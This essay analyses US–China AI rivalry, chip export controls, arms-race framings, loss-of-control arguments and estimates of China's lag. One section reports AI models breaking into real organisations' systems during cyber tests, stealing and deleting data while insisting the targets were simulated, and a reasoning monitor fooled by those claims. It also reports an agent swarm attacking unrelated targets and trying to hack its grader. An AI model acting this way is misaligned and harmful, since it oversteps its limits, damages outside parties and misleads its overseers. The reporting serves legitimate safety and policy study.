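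### Results that would count against each logic

If a Chinese laboratory matched the best American models using only Chinese-made chips, the case for denial would be much weaker, because the controls would have failed at their purpose. If the laboratory used smuggled or rented Nvidia chips, supporters of denial could reasonably answer that chips do matter and that the government should enforce its rules. The same model could therefore support opposite policies depending on which chips trained it, and Chinese companies have good reasons to hide that information.

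Denying chips would also look like a mistake if Amodei's critical period passed and no country had gained a decisive capability. The United States would have given up a large market and encouraged a competitor for a few months' lead that it never needed. The lead would still have been useful if hospitals and banks had used the time to secure their software.

The case for sales would be weaker if Chinese companies bought Nvidia chips in large numbers and Huawei's output still grew just as fast. The H200 licences might have tested this, but about 80,000 chips in one quarter are too few to show an effect. It is easier to examine whether Chinese developers are locked in to Nvidia's software. If those who have used it for years can move their models to Huawei with a few weeks' work and little loss of speed, continued sales will not keep them on Nvidia for long.

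A serious cyberattack by a model trained or run on legally exported chips would damage Huang's position more than any loss of market share. He agreed in the podcast that it would not be good if a Chinese company were first to find the flaws in American software, even if it used Nvidia hardware. When Patel asked how building on American technology would prevent such attacks, Huang said there was "no guarantee either way".

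## Loss of control under each framing

The dispute over chip exports is about which country will own the most capable AI, but owning a system is much less useful if it doesn't do what its owner wants. Strategists who compare AGI to a weapon usually assume that the winner will control it, or that a long lead will leave time to learn how. Those who compare it to electricity treat misalignment like faults in cars, as a problem for testing, monitoring and the courts. Both groups would be wrong if a sufficiently capable system pursued its own aims and resisted correction.

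### Buying time with a lead

The danger of losing control of AI is one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting the United States far ahead of China. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he compares a lead of two months with one of two years. With two months, he thinks, the United States would have "no margin at all for safety" and would rush through its own intelligence explosion for fear of China's. With two years, it could "cash in" some of the lead. It could, for example, delay for six months in the middle of the explosion, or move a large share of its computing power to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

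A six-month delay for safety work would use a quarter of a two-year lead and six months of the seven-month lead that Pimpale attributes to the United States today. It would last three times as long as a two-month lead. The leader also needs the time for other purposes. Pimpale expects that building the forces for a disarming nuclear strike would take at least two years, so a country that spent six months of a two-year lead on safety would have too little time left to build them.

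Nobody knows how long the safety work would take. In 2023, OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment in four years, which Amadori and colleagues cite to illustrate the dominance doctrine's assumption that people will stay in control. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible within a year, and four years is twice the lead that Aschenbrenner considers healthy. Some of the research can happen before the race gets tight, and AI systems might do the rest much faster than people would. But the leader would then have to rely on systems it didn't yet trust to judge whether their successors were safe.

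### If the weapon doesn't obey

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept Aschenbrenner's premise for the sake of argument but reach the opposite conclusion. The premise is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. People would lose control of such a system if they could no longer constrain it when it acted in ways they did not intend. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they argue that the premise makes the risk worse in two ways.

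If AGI is a superweapon, losing control of it would do more damage, because a system that can defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. Losing control would also be more likely. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in capability. Control methods that worked on the previous system might then fail on the far more capable one, and developers would have little time to invent new ones. A race makes this harder by drawing money and researchers away from control and towards capability.

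This argument shows that the risk rises with the prize, but not that racing is always a mistake. Katzke and Futerman give a counterexample. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If Washington regards Chinese superintelligence as no better than losing control, it will go ahead. Its choice would change if haste raised the chance of losing control above 20 percent, or if inspections lowered the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent.

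They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back. In their illustration, both states score 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Let q be the chance that the rival will hold back. Restraint is the better choice if

10q > 2q + (1 − q)

This is true whenever q is above about 11 percent, so a state would need only a little trust in its rival. But the result depends on the low score of 2 for winning alone. With a score of 8, q would have to be at least 33 percent, and with a score of 11 the state would race whatever it expected its rival to do. People who are sure they could control superintelligence will put a higher value on winning, so the disagreement about racing is largely about whether superintelligence can be controlled.

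Aschenbrenner also thinks an agreement would be unstable, because a state that secretly broke it could gain a decisive lead within months. Katzke and Futerman reply that inspectors could check compliance, since a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and not be part of the ordinary economy. That looks less convincing at the end of 2026, because the companies where AI now does a growing share of AI research also sell models to millions of customers. Inspectors would have to distinguish research from commercial work in the same data centres.

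Even a perfectly obedient system would pose a problem. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well as foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier. A safe system would have to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers should. But a system that can refuse orders is in one sense less controllable, so a government would have to decide whom the AI should obey and when.

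In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, goes further than Katzke and Futerman and argues that AGI will "absorb and seek power rather than grant it". He defines AGI by its autonomy, generality and intelligence. People are so effective because they have all three, and a machine that matched the best of them in all three could replace them entirely. Aguirre considers such a system inherently uncontrollable because nobody can control something they can neither understand nor predict.

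Aguirre's claim is a better reason to demand evidence of control than to conclude that control is impossible. Doctors used anaesthetics safely for decades without knowing how they worked, because they could measure the effects and adjust the dose. However, a superhuman AI might change its behaviour when someone is watching, which would make such measurements less reliable.

Aguirre would limit the computing power that anyone may use to train or run a model, and enforce the limits partly through the chips themselves. He would encourage "Tool AI", systems that are very capable but lack at least one of the three properties. Such tools could give a country much of what advocates of the general-purpose framing want, including new medicines and more productive workers. But the limits on computing power would have to keep falling. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given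 capability every year, a limit set at an eighth of the dangerous level would be too loose after three years.

Aguirre also co-authored *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### Misalignment as a product defect

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to be a normal technology, reject the idea that a system would reach such a position unnoticed. They argue that a company would not put an AI in charge of anything important until it had proved reliable at smaller jobs. In the standard thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. A system that took instructions so literally would probably have caused trouble earlier, in a smaller job such as ordering office supplies. They also treat deception by AI systems as an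 engineering problem that developers should work on before and after release.

Liability gives companies a financial reason to do this work. Aguirre also wants strict liability, under which victims do not have to prove negligence, for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers of more limited systems would get legal protection. Aguirre could therefore support some of the same safety laws as Narayanan and Kapoor, even though he wants to prevent AGI and they want to manage it.

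The usual reply is that people learn from accidents only if they survive them. Americans made steamboats safer after a series of boiler explosions, none of which threatened the whole country. If an AI took control of its own servers and defeated attempts to shut it down, people would have no chance to correct the mistake. Liability also works badly for very large but survivable accidents. A company with $200 billion that causes a $1 trillion accident can lose only a fifth of what the accident costs.

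Regulators could step in before an accident, but they may be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

The case for treating misalignment as a product defect therefore relies on small failures coming before large ones and being similar enough for developers to learn from. It also relies on companies actually limiting what their systems can access.

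### AI as an independent actor

Both framings treat AI as something people use. Amadori and colleagues treat the view that AI will act for itself as a separate position, which they call the extinction doctrine. They also describe a dominance doctrine and a replacement doctrine. Supporters of replacement expect AI to take over some or most human work without overturning the economic or geopolitical order. They worry about mass manipulation and extreme concentrations of power, but still expect people to own the AI systems. Under the extinction doctrine, the superintelligence itself wins the race to build it, and people cannot regain control once they lose it.

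People could lose control suddenly, if a system that had seemed cooperative turned hostile once it was strong enough, or gradually, by handing one economic, political or social function after another to AI systems. The gradual path fits neither framing because it requires neither a weapon nor a defective product, and each step would look like successful diffusion. A bank might replace its analysts because AI is cheaper, and an army might let AI choose targets because a slower army would lose. The country that did best by Ding's standards might also be the furthest along this path.

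Someone who holds the extinction doctrine can agree with Aschenbrenner about how powerful AI will become and still oppose a race to build it. They can also agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that an arms race is a mistake, but would consider it reckless to release the most capable models openly. Many experts hedge across the three doctrines, as Amadori and colleagues acknowledge, and a government could reasonably do the same.

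### Claude's intrusions into real systems

Some direct evidence now exists of what capable AI systems do outside their owners' instructions. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published an alignment assessment. An automated search of about 481 million transcripts had found no other incidents as serious.

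All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside company. In each, the model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a piece of secret information. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used a password or key leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database | Kept stating that everything was simulated |
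| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real but assumed the exercise included it |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | Decided it was in a copy of the internet, then stopped when it realised it wasn't |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

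In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning referred to a simulation. It later tested that explanation by rerunning Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

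Supporters of the product-safety approach can cite much of this evidence. A properly isolated test network would have prevented all four incidents, and the filters on Anthropic's public models would have blocked the three that the company studied closely. In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic also found that it had probably contributed to the problem by leaving out some training tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible. It left them out partly because employees found the version without them more usable, and it now calls this a mistake. Companies have often traded safety for convenience, and regulators have long experience of dealing with it.

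But Narayanan and Kapoor's main safeguard, limited access, failed because of one configuration error that nobody noticed for months. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how badly the models might behave. One of its monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have flagged only about 1 percent of what Mythos 5 did, because the monitor also accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation. The figure rose to about 50 percent when Anthropic withheld the reasoning from the monitor. The simulated tests also have limits, because the newer models took harmful actions in them only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake.

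The incidents are weaker evidence for the idea of AI as an independent actor. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. The models pursued their assigned goal too aggressively, which could still be catastrophic in a more capable system but differs from seeking power. Anthropic assessed its own products, though it has released the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

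Under the weapon framing, the incidents support the view that hacking is the fastest route from a lead in AI to a usable weapon, but they also raise doubts about whether that weapon could be controlled. If a military version of Opus 4.7 attacked the wrong target because of the target's name, it might hit a neutral country's hospital or a nuclear power's command network during a crisis.

A separate incident that summer comes closer to what Aguirre fears. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to its task. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and that the swarm tried to hack the program that graded it. When Anthropic recreated a simplified version of the attack, none of the eight production models it tested carried it out, but a Claude variant deliberately trained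 to cheat for higher scores carried it out in 38 percent of runs. This suggests that flawed training can produce such behaviour, so engineers can work on the problem, but any careless developer might also create it.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Amodei wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, partly because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He thinks an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures.

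Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Under this limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

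*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) says that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they lead China. This limit is hard to reconcile with the time he wants. A seven-month lead is too short for an extra year or two, and two waits of 60 to 90 days would use up four to six months of it. Either China must slow down too, or the United States must be able to rebuild its lead as delays shorten it.

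*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), published by Forethought, argues that the US can slow frontier AI development without falling behind China. Parrack estimates that the US has nine times as much computing power as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. That might allow the American company to do research 1.9 times as fast, so it could run at a little over half speed and still keep pace. Slowing down might also be less of a setback than it seems, because OpenAI has already lost weeks to months to forced pauses, failed training runs and a cancelled release. And if Chinese companies progress partly by copying American models, slower American progress would slow them too.

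That is the best available answer to Leavy's (2026) objection in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, but the margin depends on how China organises its research. If China pooled all its computing power, an American company with a ninth of the American total would have no advantage. The United States would also have to keep its export controls and protect its laboratories from spies. Parrack acknowledges that the laboratories are not on course to keep out a determined state, and suggests using some of the extra time to secure them.

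Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that China's AI will remain an obedient tool of the state. The criticism is only partly fair. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks, and that "even if they avoid those risks", China could dominate democracies militarily. However, he also describes the American companies as carefully preventing those risks, which is hard to accept after the summer's incidents. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

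Amodei's position combines parts of both framings. Like Aschenbrenner, he wants to use a lead to make time for safety work, and Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says democracies mainly need to avoid squandering their advantage. The evaluators and audits he proposes are closer to ordinary product regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the industry should not police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. Legislation would partly answer this objection, since the rules would apply to Anthropic too and officials could enforce them.

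Coordination with China is the hardest step. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate while keeping its export controls, but Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. A country that expects to stay behind has little to gain from accepting a pace set by the leader, unless it fears losing control of AI more than it fears losing the race. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help each side learn from the other's accidents but would not require either to slow down.

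## Whether calling AGI a superweapon provokes a race

A government deciding whether to slow down has to guess what its rival will do, and the rival's public statements are part of the evidence. If Americans keep describing AGI as a weapon that will decide the contest with China, they may persuade China to build it. Critics of race talk therefore call it a self-fulfilling prophecy. The theory is sound, and the lobbying in Washington is well documented, but there is much less evidence that American statements have changed Chinese policy.

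### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state takes steps to protect itself, a rival sees them as a threat and responds, and both end up less safe although neither wanted a fight. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect AGI to produce an intense security dilemma because an AI lead is so hard to measure that each government may fear the other is about to make a sudden jump.

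Calling AGI a superweapon can make this worse in two ways. It suggests that the speaker intends to race, and it raises the value that everyone puts on winning. A simple game, similar to the trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*, shows the two effects separately. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back, and the table gives the payoffs to one of them.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
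|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the rival races. Holding back is at least as good as racing if

4(1 − p) ≥ 3(1 − p) + 2p

This is true as long as p is at most one third. Suppose both states start with p at 25 percent, and a series of belligerent speeches raises it to 40 percent. Holding back is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race and get 2 each, instead of the 4 each would have got if both had held back. Each then sees the other racing and concludes that it was right to worry.

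The second route changes the payoffs. If a state comes to believe that racing alone is worth 6, racing beats holding back by 2 points whatever the rival does. Fear of losing also makes racing more attractive. If holding back alone means subjugation and is worth −5 instead of 0, the limit in the original game falls from one third to one eighth.

The remedies differ too. Inspections and reassurance can lower p, which is enough if the problem is mistrust. They help much less if both states are convinced that the winner takes everything, because each would then race even against a rival it trusted.

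### The case that race talk is self-fulfilling

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race. They worried that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation instead. An article in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) similarly argued that the perception of a race would lead everyone to rush unsafe systems into use.

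In a passage from *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the story of an AGI race come almost entirely from the West. He adds that many of the people who promote the story profit from it, and he fears that it could come true if enough people act on it.

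Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the history of that promotion to 2017, when Beijing published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030 and Americans began to fear losing to China. The same year, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, in trouble with the Senate over Facebook's handling of personal data, warned that restricting American companies would let Chinese ones get ahead. In 2024 opponents of California's bill SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for powerful models, said it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan and cited it in support of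 every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms-race framing has led the United States to sacrifice domestic regulation. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, leading members of both parties talked about beating China, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

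This is good evidence that companies cite the race to get what they want, but it is harder to show that the argument decides the outcome. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his stated objection was that it singled out the largest models, whatever they were used for. A year later he signed a weaker law on the safety of frontier models, while the supposed race was still going on. People can also profit from a claim that is true, so the lobbying doesn't settle whether China is racing.

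These works are less independent of each other than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the 2018 paper and the research on which much of Transformer's history is based. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which, when it was called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the organisations that helped shape Biden's chip policy.

### The missile gap

The Cold War missile race was based partly on a false estimate. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American officials and journalists warned of a "missile gap". By some estimates, the Soviets would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his presidential campaign. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still more than the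 handful the Soviets actually had.

The United States nevertheless deployed about 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the decade. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans. By then the Soviet Union was also building quickly, and it had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by the end of the decade. In the game's terms, the United States had overestimated p, and its buildup helped make the estimate true.

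Americans also had good reason to believe in the missile gap because Nikita Khrushchev had boasted, falsely, that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. But the false estimate does not explain the whole build-up. President Eisenhower had started the Minuteman programme before Kennedy took office, and Kennedy kept expanding the force after he knew that the Soviets were behind. Military planners wanted the missiles, and Kennedy could hardly cut them after campaigning on the claim that America was weak.

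The parallel with Altman's warning in 2017 is fairly close, since in both cases someone who wanted money exaggerated a rival's programme. But a false belief about AI could last longer, because photographs eventually showed how many missiles the Soviets had but can't show how good a Chinese model is.

### Commercial competition

The main objection to the provocation argument is that the race, or something very like it, would have happened anyway. Companies were trying to build AGI before governments took much interest. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, four years after its founders set out to build general intelligence. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) note in *The Compute Coalition* that the biggest American technology companies are spending about 2 percent of the country's output on computing clusters this year. They are doing so mostly to keep up with one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh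 himself agrees that the real race to AGI is between companies based mainly in the United States, which is a reason to doubt that speeches about China started it.

A president could not hide the technology's value by staying silent, either. Chinese engineers can use American models, read the research and see what the companies spend. Anyone can also read Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which says AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations.

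The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a different objection in the Perry World House collection. She sees the danger in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states guess at each other's abilities and intentions. A faster and more open race could be safer, because it would give states shared expectations. Open discussion of AGI's military importance might then help, if it was accurate. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so exaggerated claims about AGI could be as dangerous as a real weapon. For example, a state might attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible.

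Commercial and national competition also affect each other. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) reports the historian Niall Ferguson's argument that Washington leaves the race between companies unregulated largely because of the race with China. On this view, controlling the companies would require an agreement between the two countries. California's law suggests that some regulation is possible without one. But if Ferguson is broadly right, talk of a superweapon has its main effect at home, where it makes people reluctant to regulate the companies, even though it didn't start the race between them.

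### Chinese policy before and after

American declarations that AGI is a superweapon should affect China differently from American chip controls. If the Chinese government feared losing a race to a superweapon, it would probably pool its computing power in one national project, keep its researchers in the country and publish less. If it lost access to foreign chips, it would spend heavily on making its own and on getting more out of the ones it had.

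China has plainly done the second. Its third national semiconductor fund, set up in May 2024 after two rounds of American controls, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), compared with about 200 billion for the 2019 fund. The controls were not the only cause of this growth, because the 2019 fund was already about 50% larger than the first, set up in 2014. In a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, a speaker quoted the head of DeepSeek as saying that money had never been the problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". According to Phenomenal World (2025), the restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

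There are few public signs that China is racing to build AGI. Transformer notes that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, came out a month after the American Action Plan announced a race for global dominance, and it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term can also be translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which is less dramatic.

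| Chinese step | What came before it | Likelier American cause |
|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, July 2017 | Little American talk of an AI race | Neither |
| Third chip fund, May 2024 | Chip controls of 2022 and 2023 | Chip controls |
| Bank of China's pledge of 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years, January 2025 | A call in Washington for an AGI Manhattan Project, new chip controls, and the Stargate announcement | Impossible to separate |
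| AI+ Initiative, August 2025 | The American AI Action Plan | Neither, judging by its content |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 | More than a year of race talk and changing chip rules | Impossible to separate |

Some observers interpret the evidence differently. Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that Beijing now regards general intelligence as both attainable and necessary, and wants to combine it with wide adoption. It cites the head of Alibaba, who called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not, and may never be, the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. In January 2025 the Chinese military's newspaper ran a full-page article on how AGI would change war, available in English as *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2026). Amadori and colleagues also cite a report that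 China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Governments take such precautions with weapons scientists, but a government worried about trade secrets or arrests might do the same.

If Chinese interest in AGI is rising, American speeches are only one possible reason. Jamestown's evidence begins with the success of DeepSeek's R1 model, which would have encouraged Beijing whatever anyone said in Washington. A secret programme would not appear in published plans.

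Export controls also reveal more about a government's intentions than speeches do. Suppose, using invented figures, that a Chinese analyst starts with a 25 percent estimate that the United States is racing for a decisive weapon. If a racing government would make warlike speeches 90 percent of the time, and one that only wanted votes and investment would make them 80 percent of the time, hearing one should raise the estimate to just 27 percent. If a racing government would cut off chips 80 percent of the time and any other government 20 percent of the time, a chip ban should raise the estimate from 25 to 57 percent. Speeches are weak evidence in practice because they are easy to make and American officials use the word "race" about many subjects.

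The superweapon idea may have provoked China mainly by leading to American chip controls. According to Transformer, Biden's controls arose partly from the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly describes a policy of helping American companies pursue AGI while slowing China down. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the exchange of controls and countermeasures a snowball effect, and expects a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. But China would have wanted its own chips whatever reason Washington gave for withholding them.

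The clearest case of American words changing Chinese behaviour concerns chip sales. Howard Lutnick said that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese leaders had found the remark insulting, and that officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips partly for that reason. This suggests that statements can matter, but Lutnick's came from the general-purpose side of the argument. UTS (2025) also points to China's suspicions about the security of Nvidia's chips, over which it had summoned the company.

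The one direct report of harm from race talk itself comes from a conference in Shanghai that Sacks was attending when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but it describes a plausible way for American hawks to weaken Chinese moderates. Even so, Tsinghua CISS says unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts have continued for several years, on subjects that include loss of control.

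Experiments could in principle provide better evidence than dates. The 2011 study that described crime to some readers as a "beast" and to others as a "virus" shows how to isolate the effect of wording, but its subjects were choosing between crime policies and had no foreign rival to fear. Wargames come closer to the conditions of an international race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on years of games about advanced AI and warns that a state which is behind might launch a catastrophic attack when its rival seems about to deploy a decisive system. Players generally portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, and the companies as less responsible than either. To test the provocation argument, organisers would have to run the same game with many groups and call AI a weapon for only half of them. Most players would still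 not be Chinese officials, so the results might not show how those officials would react.

The evidence supports the claim that chip controls affected Chinese chipmaking, and a weaker claim linking race talk to American regulation. It doesn't show that American declarations have started a Chinese race to AGI, but it doesn't rule out that they have made one more likely.

### Jacob Stokes's proposal

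A proposal made in Washington in September 2026 reached Chinese-language readers. *Superpowers and AGI*, which Jacob Stokes of CNAS had published a week earlier, recommended that Washington run an exercise to work out when and how it might block a Chinese AGI project. On 3 September he told an online audience that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. According to *"Reckless in the Extreme"* (2026), a report on the Chinese-language site Huaqiao (华侨网), he listed diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military options, including strikes on data centres before China had AGI.

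Stokes was asking officials to study these measures, and he acknowledged that strikes could lead to a general war. A Chinese planner could still see the proposal as a reason to hold back or as a reason to race. If racing alone is worth 6, a 50 percent chance of a strike that leaves the racer with nothing brings its expected value back down to 3, where holding back can again be the better choice. But the planner might instead conclude that a technology Americans would risk a nuclear war to stop must be worth having. The proposal also gives China a reason to hide and disperse its data centres, which would make its intentions harder to read.

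By 7.41 the next morning, the Chinese outlet Guancha (观察者网) had reported in the headline of *"Reckless in the Extreme"* (2026) that an American think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centres. The version on Huaqiao said that a think tank's report is not a government decision, but that discussing such strikes openly still poisons the atmosphere.

Hu Xijin (胡锡进, 2026), a former editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, was much less restrained in *If the US Strikes China's Data Centres, Hit Back at Its Homeland*. He said he was writing as a private person. He warned readers not to treat the proposal as one man's fantasy, since Stokes had worked in the White House and might return to government. Hu would treat a strike as a declaration of war and answer it with attacks on American bases and data centres in Asia and on targets in the United States, using long-range missiles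 with conventional warheads. He urged China to get past 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible.

By his own account, Hu had called for more warheads many times before Stokes gave him a new argument for them, and the Pentagon had already forecast that China would pass 1,000 by 2030. Neither Hu nor the article on Huaqiao called for China to build AGI faster. Both treated the proposal as a threat of attack, and Hu responded by calling for preparation for war. A superweapon declaration might therefore contribute to a nuclear arms race but not to an AI race.

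Neither commentary is an official statement of the Chinese government. But Hu also hoped that a Chinese think tank would publish an equally blunt reply. Americans who favour strikes could quote such a reply as evidence that China was preparing to fight over AGI.

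## What would show which framing fits

Evidence can separate the two framings only where they predict different things. Rising scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, mostly don't help. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, who expect AI to transform the world within a decade. All five thought AI might outscore human experts on nearly every existing benchmark by 2027 or 2028. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years, so a record score gives neither side a reason to change its mind.

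The essay also suggests that "strong AGI", a system that can do virtually everything top human experts do, but faster and cheaper, would settle the argument. Both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology until someone builds such a system. If companies built and deployed one within the next decade, the effects would not be normal at all. The general-purpose framing could therefore fit all the evidence until strong AGI arrives and then fail, so the most valuable indicators are those that show whether strong AGI is close.

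### The American lead in months

Estimates of China's lag behind the United States made in 2026 range from about six weeks to eleven months. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July, had all but erased the American lead. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), explains much of the spread in estimates. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on a popular index that favours everyday coding and office tasks, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, which accounts for the difficulty of each test.

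These backward-looking figures measure the time since American models were as good as the Chinese model is now. A forward-looking gap is the time China will need to match the best American model. scaling01 estimated that gap at 8.6 to 11 months for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April because of its hacking ability. A strategist worried about a weapon should care more about the forward-looking gap, because it measures how long the owner would have a model no rival could match. But it is less certain, because it depends on a forecast of Chinese progress.

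In May, CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind and found that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suspects a political agenda and cites independent measurements showing a roughly constant gap. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14.

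The newest figures still differ. On 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models. A week earlier, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that export controls and a crackdown on training models on the outputs of American ones could bring the Chinese lag to nine months. Both could be right, since Raschka measured the present gap and Ahmed described a possible future one.

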